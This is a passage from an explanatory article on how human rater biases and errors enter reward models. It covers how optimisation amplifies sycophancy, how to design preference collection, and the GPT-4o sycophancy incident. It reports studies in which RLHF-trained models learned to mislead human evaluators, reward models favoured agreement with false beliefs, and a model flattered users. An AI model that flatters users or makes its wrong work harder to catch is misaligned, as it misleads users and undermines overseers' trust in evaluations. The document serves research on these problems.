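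Unlike length, agreement can be reversed without editing either response, by changing the opinion stated in the prompt. Suppose response A says a plan will work and B says it won't. If the user in the prompt expects success, the log-odds of choosing A are d + β. If the user expects failure, they are d − β. Half the difference is β, just as swapping the order of responses lets a researcher measure position effects. Sharma and colleagues tested chatbots in a similar way, by adding a line in which the user liked or disliked an argument. The method would work for outside raters but not for Arena voters, because researchers can't switch the opinions those voters bring.

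Current evidence suggests that raters' average preference for agreement is modest, and that it is strongest in particular datasets and on particular kinds of claim. A modest bias can still matter because training can amplify it, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

### Familiar wording

Raters may also prefer text that sounds like text they have read before. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge statements as truer when they are easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting preference "typicality bias".

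To measure it, they needed a number for how typical a response is. They used a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text. The more probable the base model finds a response, the more it resembles ordinary writing. Their formula for a response's score is

score = true usefulness + α × log-probability under the base model + noise

where a positive α (alpha) means that raters reward typical wording even when usefulness is equal. This is the βx term of the error model with one particular feature as x.

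The researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first dataset in the series. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers tested whether the more typical response was rated more helpful. Measuring typicality by average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

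If α is in log-odds, a value of 0.57 means that a response whose tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as its rival's, a large difference in wording, would win 64% of the time. If its tokens were 1.2 times as probable, it would win about 53% of the time.

The estimate assumes that correctness is all that makes a response useful, which seems too narrow. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Part of α is therefore probably a reasonable preference for good prose. Raters also gave the correctness scores, on a coarse scale, so responses with equal scores can still differ in accuracy. The study shows that typical responses do better among pairs with equal correctness ratings, but not how much better they would do if the responses were otherwise equal.

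*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, and that such effects persist as preference datasets grow.

Preferring familiar wording may not be an error in any single comparison. A person who asks for one joke about coffee may be happiest with a conventional one, even on reflection. This preference becomes a problem when a model gives thousands of people the same joke. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that typicality bias is one cause of such narrow output, because it breaks ties among equally good responses. Raters can't object to the lack of variety because they see only two responses at a time, and variety can only be judged across many.

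### When everyone misses the same flaw

The reactions described so far come from features that raters can see, whereas a hidden flaw lowers d without changing anyone's choice.

When raters can't see a flaw, their agreement is no evidence that a response is free of it. Suppose 20% of responses contain a serious flaw, and each rater independently approves 90% of sound responses. If raters can see the flaws and approve only 40% of flawed responses, five approvals cut the chance of a flaw from 20% to 0.4%. If they can't see the flaws, they approve 90% of flawed responses too, and the chance of a flaw stays at 20% no matter how many raters approve.

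Raters can see some flaws and not others. If half of the flawed responses have visible flaws and half have hidden ones, the first approval lowers the chance that a response is flawed from 20% to 15%, and by the fifth it is 11%. Further approvals barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining flaws are hidden. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, points out more generally that all the raters of an item can agree and be wrong.

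A vote also tends to discard a flaw that only a few raters notice, like the invented citation in the earlier example. If each of five raters independently has a 20% chance of noticing it, at least one will notice it 67% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 6% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether people can recognise persuasive falsehoods. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. For each, five workers chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. To make the agreeing response persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The workers were not selected for holding the misconceptions, and they had no internet access.

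Raters usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The researchers considered majority votes as well as individual choices, and concluded that non-expert feedback may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy. Since the raters had no stake in the user's opinion, the experiment is better evidence of missing knowledge than of a liking for agreement. The test was also hard by design, because it used responses ranked first among 4,096 candidates, and few responses in an ordinary dataset are so heavily selected.

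### Approval of wrong answers after preference training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong answers before and after a model learns from preferences. In one task the model answered questions about long passages and argued for each answer, and in the other it wrote short programs. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could tell when a rater was wrong.

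For the questions, they trained two models, each with a different reward model. One reward model was based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They chose this method because raters in a pilot study had relied on simple tests of their own. The test results matched people's verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts matched one another.

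Training made raters approve the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often but barely improved its accuracy. The next table shows how often raters approved wrong answers on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The last two columns show how often a majority of five raters would approve a wrong answer if they judged independently and every wrong answer were equally convincing.

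| Task and source of the reward | One rater, before training | One rater, after training | Majority of five, before | Majority of five, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 33% | 77% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 44% | 84% |
| Programs, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 16% | 46% |

Training raised raters' error rate on wrong answers to the questions from below one half to above it. A majority vote among five raters would therefore have caught more of the wrong answers than a single rater before training, but fewer afterwards.

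After training, the model's wrong answers were harder to catch because their arguments were more consistent and its programs failed in fewer obvious ways. The raters were not careless. Those judging questions used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after the model's training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual raters became less accurate, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result.

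When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem. The models were small and from 2023, and the effect may differ in size in current systems.

### Experts, time and tools

Raters in this experiment had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The recorded right answers came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so someone who read the passage could see the flaws. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so it is unclear how much of the rise in approval would remain if raters had more time.

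The people who judged arguments to train one of the reward models had no time limit, but approval of wrong answers still rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. More time during data collection was not enough by itself to prevent this increase, though the reward model could have introduced faults that were not in the people's judgments.

The gap between researchers and paid raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues suggests that experts find more flaws, though the comparison doesn't separate expertise from effort and motivation. Some comparisons need expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vague responses themselves, because most were about language technology and a layperson might not notice that a broad, confident overview said very little. Their agreement score was 85.7%, the highest for any of the five features. However, experts lose their advantage outside their field, and a panel of experts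 from one field will share that field's blind spots.

Tools can help raters find hidden flaws without requiring every rater to be an expert. In a 2024 study led by Akbir Khan, two AI models argued for opposite answers to questions about stories that human judges couldn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI reported the same year that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

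Both kinds of help depend on an AI noticing what the rater would miss, so its mistakes can affect every rater who uses it, as wrong suggested answers do. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, this risk was lower when raters saw only search results and quotations.

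## What training does with the errors that survive

Raters' errors affect first the reward model and then the language model during optimisation, when the developer trains it to earn high scores from the reward model. Random errors make those scores less reliable. A bias that raters share becomes part of the scores, and optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the language model.

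### How random errors shrink the scores

Suppose raters choose response A over response B with probability p, and a software fault reverses a random share ε (epsilon) of the recorded labels. A's new share of the choices is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

A's lead over 50% shrinks, but A stays ahead unless the fault reverses half of the labels or more. If the true gap is 1 in log-odds, A's share and the gap that a Bradley–Terry model infers are as follows:

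| Labels reversed | A's share of choices | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

If random errors halve every gap, a developer can restore the original effect by optimising twice as hard. But this also doubles the effect of any mistakes in the reward model caused by too little data.

Wu tested the effect on real data by training reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on 160,800 of Anthropic's comparisons after randomly swapping the labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of them. The main measure was the margin, the reward model's score for the response people chose minus its score for the one they rejected. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average margin, and swapping about 33% halved the larger model's.

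The formula only roughly matches these figures. It predicts that small gaps halve at 25% and large ones sooner, so the larger model withstood errors better than the formula predicts. That model may not have learned the full gaps from the clean labels in its single pass through the data. The 33% figure is also an estimate from a curve fitted to the results, because Wu tested no rate between 30% and 50%.

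Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, was a much weaker warning sign. For the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy fell so little partly because random swaps mostly preserve which response scores higher. Changes in ranking can also offset one another. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from one trained on clean labels, but nearly as many of these changes corrected mistakes as introduced them.

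### Falling back on length

The weakened models also relied more on length. The ordinary correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50% it was 0.15, because the scores had shrunk toward zero. Wu also reports 0.39 for 50%, but that is a rank correlation.

Random swaps weaken the evidence about length as well as quality, so it isn't obvious why length should matter more. One possible reason is that the model tends to score long responses highly whatever the labels are. Suppose scores have a quality part with a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated length part with a standard deviation of 0.16. The correlation between score and length is then about 0.16. If swaps halve the quality part and leave the length part alone, the correlation rises to 0.30. The result at 50% supports this explanation,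 because with half the labels swapped, they contain almost no information about length, yet the model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

### Errors on close pairs

Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins severely damaged the reward model, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. After the small-margin reversal, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on clean labels, compared with 23% after the large-margin reversal and 20% after reversing a random 30%.

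Unsure raters would probably do less damage than Wu did by consistently reversing every close pair, because raters who guess would still pick the better response about half the time.

The result is surprising if these pairs were true near-ties, because raters choose between near-ties almost at random, and reversing such choices should change little. But many of the pairs may have had real differences that are hard for a reward model to detect. Reversing their labels would then train the model toward the opposite preference.

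### When scores rise but responses don't improve

In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu applied this to 200 prompts, with up to 64 responses each, and scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on clean labels. Selection improved that score by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained on clean labels, but did not improve it when half the labels were swapped.

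The reward model trained on half-swapped labels still gave its own selections higher scores as N grew, because the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of four, even if all are random. A developer who watched only these scores would think the responses were improving.

The experiment's main limits are that Wu didn't train a language model on the scores and used reward models much smaller than most in production. The clean reward model also learned from the same raters, so it couldn't reveal biases they shared.

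### From biased choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a shared bias passes through training. They consider prompts in which a user expresses a false belief and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. The result depends on how often raters choose the agreeing response over the correcting one.

The researchers convert that probability into log-odds for each such pair and average the results. If a Bradley–Terry model fits the choices exactly and the data are unlimited, this average equals the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every pair, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

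Agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each win 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09. The reward model gives agreeing responses a slightly lower average score than the responses they are compared with, because the fawning ones almost always lose and their very low scores pull down the average.

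Real choices rarely fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the researchers also prove a version that allows for error. If every actual and predicted probability lies between 20% and 80%, and the predictions are off by 5 percentage points on average, the reward gap can be at most 0.31 smaller than the average log-odds of raters' choices, so a bias of 0.4 would still produce a positive gap.

### How optimisation enlarges the gap

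Developers usually train the language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal solution to this problem, each response's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(η × reward)

where η (eta) is the strength of optimisation. A higher η means a weaker penalty for changing.

Suppose the language model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before optimisation. Every agreeing response has a reward of 0.4 and every correcting one has a reward of 0. With η = 5, the weight of each agreeing response rises by a factor of e², or 7.4. The new share of agreeing responses is

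(0.3 × 7.4) / (0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7) = 76%

The direction of the change depends on the raters, and its size depends on η:

| Strength (η) | Agreement if raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time | Agreement if they choose it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

If each label were the majority vote of five such raters, the gap would start at 0.77, as calculated earlier, and the share of agreeing responses would rise to 95% at a strength of 5.

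Shapira and colleagues state the general rule as a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. Let A be 1 for an agreeing response and 0 for a correcting one. Then

change in the agreement rate = covariance of A and e^(η × reward) / average of e^(η × reward)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the language model's responses before optimisation. Agreement therefore rises exactly when the average of e^(η × reward) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones.

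When optimisation is weak, training changes the rate of agreement with false beliefs by approximately η × p(1 − p) × reward gap, where η is the optimisation strength and p is the starting rate. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, p(1 − p) is small, so training increases agreement only slightly. With a starting rate of 1%, the same reward gap and η = 5 would raise the rate only to 7%.

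### When stronger optimisation reverses the change

Average rewards determine the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak. As η grows, e^(η × reward) gives more weight to the few highest-scoring responses.

Suppose agreeing responses all still score 0.4, but 95% of correcting responses score −0.1 and the other 5% are excellent and score 1.9, so correcting responses still average 0. At a strength of 1, agreement rises from 30% to 35%. At a strength of 5, it falls below 1%, because nearly all responses are then excellent corrections. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing responses score extremely well. A developer who measures only the average reward gap could therefore be wrong about whether agreement will rise or fall.

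Best-of-N selection picks the response with the highest score, however small its lead. If every agreeing response scores higher than every correcting one, a correction is selected only when all N responses are corrections. If 30% of responses agree before selection, the rate rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, with four responses and to more than 99% with sixteen. A gap of 0.04 between agreeing and correcting responses would have the same effect as a gap of 0.4. In practice, rewards also vary for other reasons, so a small gap wouldn't decide every selection.

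### How often reward models favour false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions with added pressure from a user, who either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

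The agreeing responses had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreeing with the user, and applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different language model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. A language model trained by reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than it had before that training.

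The instructions may have inflated or reduced the measured gaps. A response written to support the user may be warmer or longer as well as more agreeable, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contained no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ (lambda), from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement:

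λ = (1/η) × log(average e^(η × reward) of agreeing responses / average e^(η × reward) of correcting responses)

If the result is negative, optimisation already reduces agreement and no penalty is needed. In the worked example, λ is log(7.4)/5, or 0.4, which cancels the whole reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. The researchers prove that, among all language models that meet this limit, the penalised model is closest to what ordinary optimisation would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what it learns from the rest of the reward.

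The penalty for endorsing a user's false belief doesn't remove the language model's initial tendency to agree with users. It also requires a way to detect both that the belief is false and that the response endorses it. A response can endorse a belief by leaving out the objections to it, which is hard to distinguish from neutrality. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, optimisation will favour responses that exploit them.

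The researchers also describe a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average, because calculating a separate one for each prompt would take a lot of computation. They didn't test either version. They cite a 2024 study by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### How much agreement training adds in practice

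The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can assign any score, and perfect optimisation. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the increase in agreement may be much smaller than in the worked example.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models at successive stages of training, using three tests. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered sycophancy in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which models learn to imitate example responses.

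These findings count against the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. They are consistent with the mathematics, under which agreement can fall whenever the reward favours correction. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three models' preference data, chosen responses activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy more strongly than rejected ones did, so the data contained some preference for agreement.

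Biases from earlier preference training may also have entered through the example responses. Many of these came from more advanced models that had been trained on preference data, and the researchers couldn't trace that influence.

In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a bias grew during optimisation, although an AI judge rather than human raters supplied the rewards. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small language model with instructions that emphasised it and another with instructions that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement was higher in the models trained with the emphasising instructions, by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. These models were more sycophantic than their counterparts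 for all 20 values. For randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, caused it to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

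OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

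Adding a new signal can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the primary reward favours correction by 0.2 and user feedback favours agreement by 0.6. If feedback makes up a quarter of the total reward, the two cancel, and a model that agrees 30% of the time continues to do so. If feedback makes up 40%, the combined reward favours agreement by 0.12, and agreement rises to 44% at a strength of 5. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used.

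OpenAI's tests didn't reveal the problem clearly. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials partly measure thumbs-up ratings, so a bias toward agreement could improve the test results as well as the training reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the company later called its decision to release it anyway "the wrong call".

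### User ratings and paid comparisons

The GPT-4o case is evidence about user ratings more than about paid comparisons. A user who clicks thumbs-up has chosen to give a rating and is usually judging one response to their own question, whereas a paid rater typically compares two responses to someone else's question. In a paid comparison, the rater's severity cancels out and the developer can counterbalance the order of the responses, but neither safeguard applies to a thumbs-up. OpenAI doesn't say how much of its primary reward came from paid comparisons, so the case doesn't show whether those comparisons limited the sycophancy or contributed to it.

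Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to favour a response that confirms it. They didn't test this. Arena's voters strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, which is consistent with the conjecture but may have other causes.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Conversations that an AI classifier flagged as likely to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when there were signs that the AI had already distorted a user's actions or value judgments, and those signs often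 included regret.

The higher ratings suggest that users often fail to notice the distortion. If so, collecting more thumbs-up ratings would not correct the reward. The ratings don't prove that users preferred the distortion, because they applied to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a response that challenged them.

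## Collecting comparisons so that errors cancel

Before collecting comparisons, a developer can plan to randomise them so that some biases change direction from one judgment to the next and cancel. Other biases survive any design, but the developer can estimate their size by including the right comparisons. Suppose a developer can pay for 9,000 judgments and wants a reward model that tracks response quality rather than raters' habits.

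### Random order for every rater

Position effects are the easiest to address. The software randomly chooses which response comes first, separately for each rater, and saves that order with the judgment. The orders can still be unbalanced by chance. If five raters judge a pair, all five see the same order one time in sixteen. Software can avoid this by assigning the orders in balanced sets. When each pair gets only one judgment, the developer can balance across pairs instead, so that each model's responses come first half of the time.

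The software should also shuffle the pairs separately for each rater, to spread out the effects of fatigue and of the previous pair. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that shuffling conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item to label by how much the model would learn from it. A developer could let the algorithm choose a batch of pairs and then shuffle the batch for each rater.

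### Several wordings and layouts

Showing every rater the same question wording and screen layout adds the same framing error to every judgment. Randomly assigning each rater one of several wordings and layouts lets part of that error average out.

Suppose the wordings a developer might reasonably choose shift the log-odds by μ on average, and by amounts that vary around μ with a standard deviation of τ. With F wordings drawn at random,

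typical framing error = √(μ² + τ²/F)

If μ is 0 and τ is 0.4, the typical error is 0.4 with one wording and 0.2 with four. But adding wordings doesn't reduce μ. If every wording leads raters to think of "helpful" as "informative", rotating the wordings won't make them consider emotional support.

Rotation also doesn't show which frame is right. In the earlier example, 60% of raters chose response A when asked which response was more useful, and 40% when asked which one they would rather receive. Using both questions equally gives 50%, which is wrong for a developer who wanted to measure usefulness. Rotation therefore suits wordings that the developer considers equivalent, while different criteria need separate questions and records.

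Because each rater is assigned a version at random, any large difference between the groups must come from the frame. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, used this kind of comparison. Raters judged the same pairs with and without a label identifying the advertisement, on the same interface and in random order. When the researchers repeatedly split the judgments in half, the preferences estimated from the two halves matched almost perfectly (reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it). A developer therefore could not have used reproducibility to choose between the two conditions.

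Each extra version leaves fewer raters per version. Suppose 300 raters judge 30 pairs each, and the share of pairs in which a rater chooses the longer response has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across raters. With four versions, each group has 75 raters, and comparing two groups would reliably detect a difference of about 7 points but could miss a smaller one.

Testing question wordings first can remove the bad ones, whereas rotating wordings would only dilute their effect. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend using language that a thirteen-year-old could read and asking people in interviews how they understood each question. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran three pilots with five raters each before collecting judgments about AI agents that leak private information. After the pilots, they simplified the instructions, gave each rater fewer items and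 added warnings when answers contradicted each other.

### Repeated pairs

Some of the budget should go on showing raters pairs they have already judged. Ghafouri and colleagues match each kind of repeat to a different problem. Repeating a pair unchanged in a later session can reveal that a rater has no settled view, rewording it can reveal a preference that depends on wording, and changing the order can reveal satisficing, which is taking the first acceptable answer to save effort.

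Each repeat should change only one thing. If a rater reverses a choice after the developer has swapped the responses and reworded the question, the developer can't tell which change was responsible. The developer also needs unchanged repeats for comparison, because raters reverse some choices even when nothing changes. In the small three-day study described earlier, they reversed 32% of their choices. A reversal rate of 35% after swapping would therefore be weak evidence of a position effect.

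Unchanged repeats also help separate noise from differences in taste. Suppose that, on one pair, half of the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time. A rater who sees the pair twice makes the same choice 70% of the time on average, but two different raters agree only 52% of the time. In general,

repeat rate − agreement rate = 2 × variance of raters' probabilities of choosing A

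If raters differed only through noise, the two rates would be equal. A large gap means raters hold stable but different views, so the developer should recruit more widely and keep every vote. If the rates are equal and both low, raters share the same weak preferences, and collecting more judgments will mostly reduce noise.

The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their first answer, so repeats should come days later. Like other consistency checks, it can't detect a bias that raters share.

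### Pairs that separate length, tone and agreement from quality

In ordinary data, longer responses are often better, so a developer can't easily tell whether raters are rewarding length or quality. In a standard regression, if the differences in quality and length between paired responses have a correlation of r, estimating the effect of length equally precisely takes 1/(1 − r²) times as many comparisons as it would with no correlation. That is 2.8 times as many when r is 0.8 and about 10 times when r is 0.95.

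The developer can avoid this by constructing the pairs, for example by inserting a factual error into a copy of a sound response and writing a short and a long form of each version. Half of the comparisons then set the sound long response against the flawed short one, and the other half reverse the lengths. Suppose the error lowers a response's log-odds of winning by 0.5 and the extra length raises them by 0.8. The sound response then wins 79% of the time when it is longer (log-odds of 1.3) and 43% when it is shorter (log-odds of −0.3). The average of the two log-odds, 0.5, is the quality gap, and half their difference, 0.8, is the effect of length. About 500 judgments would be enough to estimate the effect of length to within roughly 0.2.

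The same design works for tone, by adding or removing hedges while keeping the claims, and for agreement, by reversing the opinion the user states in the prompt. Someone other than the writer should check the rewrites, because a model asked to lengthen a response may add useful content. Broukhim and colleagues used a simpler method, drawing a quarter of their prompts from the tenth whose responses differed most in length, by at least 449 characters. This guaranteed that some pairs differed greatly in length, but the longer responses could still have been better.

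Balancing the pairs keeps the reward model from learning to score longer responses higher just because length and quality usually go together. It also lets the developer estimate the raters' own bias. But raters who favour length will still favour it in these pairs, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to do the same. Too many constructed pairs could make the training data unlike the responses the reward model will later score, so a few hundred per feature may be a sensible limit.

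### Raters who make different errors

Arbuzov distinguishes a bias that all evaluators share from one that only the members of a panel share, for example because they trained together. Recruiting evaluators from several sources reduces the panel's bias but not the universal one.

Suppose two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.4 if they work for the same vendor and 0.1 if they don't. By the effective-number calculation used earlier, six raters from one vendor count as 2.0 independent raters, three from each of two vendors count as 2.9, and one from each of six vendors count as 4.0. These correlations are invented, since nobody seems to have measured the real ones. A developer could estimate them by giving every candidate rater the same test of pairs with known answers and checking how often raters miss the same pairs.

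The total number of people matters as well. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that, with a fixed set of raters, some error remains however many examples each of them judges. For m raters who make n judgments each, the variance of an average is

variance between raters / m + variance within each rater / (mn)

Only a larger m reduces the part that comes from differences between raters. If raters' leanings toward length have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, the average leaning typically differs from the whole population's by 0.07 for 20 raters and by 0.02 for 300. Either team could supply 9,000 judgments, with 450 per person in the smaller team and 30 in the larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained open reward models, used a team of fewer than 20 trained raters.

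Differences between raters help a panel when their errors point in opposite directions, but careless raters only add noise. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, Nobre and Fontanari (2020) asked people to estimate the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. They found no significant correlation between how widely the estimates varied and how wrong the crowd was. This result doesn't contradict the identity given earlier for a crowd's squared error, though they present it as a conflict, because that identity holds for any set of numbers. Wilder guesses raise both the variance and the individual errors, so they needn't improve the average.

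Recruiting more widely may also change what the dataset measures. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that raters' culture and experience can greatly change their subjective judgments, and that a reward model should reflect its intended users. Some of the new disagreement will then reflect different preferences rather than errors. The paper also observes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so on some tasks only expert judgments can improve them. It adds that experts who can judge long texts are hard to hire.

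### Making hidden flaws visible

A varied panel will still miss a flaw that none of its members can see. Raters need separate questions about accuracy and other criteria, enough time to answer them, and something to check the response against.

In *PrivacyAlign*, raters compared responses without seeing the tool results and stored memories available to the agent, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response contained the missing information. They marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task required, then chose the better response and explained why. They agreed on 78.4% of judgments about leaks and 75.8% of those about omissions. Because they marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything, chance alone would produce 72.4% agreement on omissions. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low κ of 0.12 for omissions largely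 to this imbalance, but raters still agreed only about 3 points more often than chance.

After raters had submitted their answers, the software showed them an AI-written list of the information in each response, without any verdict, and let them revise. This order lets raters correct oversights without the list anchoring their first judgment. A developer who saves both answers can also measure how much the list changed raters' answers, and in which direction.

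In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters get reference notes retrieved for each query and score each response separately on factual grounding, safety and format before comparing the pair. But they also see an analysis of the user's intent written by the model being trained. If that analysis is wrong about the intent, every rater starts from the same mistake, so it would be safer to show it after the first judgment or leave it out.

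Changing how responses are displayed can also help. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that breaks each response into single claims, fades those that seem irrelevant and links similar claims across the two responses. In an experiment with 160 people, the interface raised accuracy by 4.7%, and by 6.4% when people were unsure of their answer. Comparisons took 18 seconds longer on average.

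That experiment measured accuracy as agreement with the choices already recorded in Anthropic's data. The interface may have helped people notice more, or it may have brought them closer to earlier raters' preferences, including their shared biases. An AI also decides which claims to fade, so it can hide the same flaw from every rater. Shi and colleagues say the design doesn't suit judgments of coherence, tone or style, for which raters need to see the original text.

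### Nine raters on 1,000 pairs or one on 9,000

The developer still has to choose between more judgments per pair and more pairs. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters' scores, where r is the reliability of one rater's scores:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from individual raters or chance. Broukhim and colleagues found an r of 0.24 for text. For nine raters, the formula then gives a reliability of 2.16/2.92, or 0.74, which matches their direct estimate.

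Suppose the score difference between two responses is as reliable as the scores themselves, and one rater's score difference has a standard deviation of 1. The plans then compare as follows:

| | Nine raters on 1,000 pairs | One rater on 9,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the result for each pair | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Typical error of an average over all pairs | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Reduction in shared bias | None | None |

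Having nine raters judge each of 1,000 pairs gives a much better answer about any one pair than having one rater judge each of 9,000 pairs. The one-rater plan is better for estimating an average across pairs in general, because pairs differ and 1,000 is a smaller sample. For such an average, the nine-rater plan is only as precise as about 3,100 singly judged pairs (9,000/2.92).

A reward model falls somewhere between these cases. If it could represent every feature of the responses that affects raters' scores, differences between pairs would no longer count as error. Both plans would then estimate its parameters about equally well, provided the 1,000 pairs were as varied as the 9,000. But real reward models have to generalise to new prompts, which favours collecting more pairs.

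Neither plan reduces shared bias, because shared bias counts as signal when reliability is calculated. If every rater adds points for length, long responses score consistently higher and reliability goes up. In the earlier example, where the better response is 200 words shorter, 57% of raters choose the worse one. Collecting one judgment per pair therefore mislabels 57% of such pairs, and taking a majority vote of nine raises that to 68%.

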